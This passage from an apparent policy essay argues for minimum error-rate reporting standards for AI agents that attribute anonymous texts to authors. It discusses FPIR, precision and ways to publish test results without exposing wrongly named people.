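The missing FPIR is the most serious gap. Without it, readers can't tell whether most of the names the agent gives would still be right if few queries were matchable.

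Running the agent on a second batch of 338 queries, all from writers it can't find, would answer much of the question. If it named nobody, its FPIR would probably be below 0.9%. Its precision would then be at least about 81% when one query in ten is matchable, assuming the other rates are as measured. The runs would cost at most about $1,350 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid.

Until someone does this, a newspaper could fairly write, "Among 338 Hacker News users who had made their identities public, the agent named the right person for 67% and the wrong person for 7%. Nobody has tested it on writers it cannot find."

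### A short list or a full file?

A useful minimum reporting standard could be very short. For the ten anonymous letters, a reader can calculate recall, precision, FMR and FPIR, as well as precision for any value of π, from five counts: right names, wrong names and abstentions for the members' letters, and names and abstentions for the outsiders' letters. A minimum report would give these counts, the number of refusals, the number of different writers, the source of the texts and the true answers, and the system's version and settings.

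Researchers already have most of this information when they finish a test, so they have little excuse for leaving it out, but a longer form would give them one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists reporting guidelines for several kinds of AI research, including REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. If a checklist that long put researchers off, they might not even report the number of wrong names.

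But five counts aren't enough for someone who plans to act on a name. They don't show whether names given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, or whether a system tested on long forum histories also works on a two-line review. A full validation file would add the calibration results, the outcome for every query, the checks for leaked answers, and the conditions in which nobody should use the system. It would also cover texts written with a chatbot's help, since Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing explanation in authorship cases.

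An employer with one bad review is unlikely to compile such a file. The company that sells the system could do it in advance, because the voice consensus lets an expert rely on an earlier test if its conditions are close enough to those of the case. If no existing test is close enough, the expert must run a new one or stop. For the employer, that would usually mean not using the system, which seems right when the alternative is to accuse someone based on an untested guess.

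Every published study should include the short list, and anyone who sells or acts on attributions should have the full file.

### Would the reports themselves do harm?

Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, prompts, tool settings, code and processed data to avoid making it easier to unmask people. This is a good reason to keep a method private, but it doesn't apply to the five counts. Knowing that an agent named 25 wrong people doesn't help anyone find the right ones, and might make a careful user hesitate. However, a table that ranks models by success shows an attacker which one to use, and a full file may reveal which settings produce the fewest mistakes.

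The version and settings are therefore the awkward items on the short list, because a result means little without them. Researchers could give them to an outside tester, who would confirm the counts and publish only the counts. Other scientists, who now have to trust the researchers who built the system, would have to trust the tester instead.

Publishing test data is a bigger problem. NIST's draft encourages evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and, as an emerging practice, transcripts. That is excellent advice for most benchmarks, but transcripts of an attribution test would name the people the system had unmasked and those it had wrongly accused. The people wrongly named may not know that the test took place, in which case they can't have agreed to it.

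Researchers can avoid most of this harm by publishing one line per query, with the outcome, the stated confidence and a broad description of the text, but not the text itself or any names. A code in place of each wrongly given name would still show whether a system repeatedly names the same people. An outside tester could hold the texts and names. NIST is already trying something similar in a programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, so attribution would need its own version of the tests.

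Even then, a tester who runs private texts through a commercial chatbot sends them to the company that operates it. Pham and colleagues found that removing the user's identity doesn't fully solve this, since the company may recognise the writer from the prompt. The tester would need the company to agree not to keep the texts or train on them, or would have to run the model on computers the company can't read. Otherwise, the test could expose its subjects and spoil the data for the next test.

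A published error rate could also make a system look more trustworthy than it is. A vendor might advertise "99% precision" without mentioning that every author in the test could be found, and a manager might take that as permission to act on any name. Leaving the rate unpublished wouldn't prevent this, since forensic examiners claimed near-perfect accuracy without any published rate. A better rule would require anyone who quotes precision to give the FPIR and the value of π too. If the FPIR is unknown, the sentence that gives the precision should say so. Some vendors would ignore the rule, but a buyer, a journalist or an opposing lawyer would at least know what to ask for.

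Finally, the results go out of date quickly. According to *Frontier Lag*, language models usually go only weeks between changes. Its checklist, VERSIO-AI, is designed to be added to other reporting standards, or used alone where there are none. With a version number and a test date, readers could see when a result no longer applies. Testers could then run the new version on the same private texts, if they are still private. For the Hacker News test, this would cost no more than the extra batch of queries above, though changes to the web would make the two results harder to compare.

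An expired result can still matter to someone an earlier version named. If a company dismissed an employee in March because of a chatbot's attribution, a tribunal in December would need the error rate of the version the company used. The developer may have withdrawn that version by then, and a report made while it was in use could be the only evidence of how often it was wrong.
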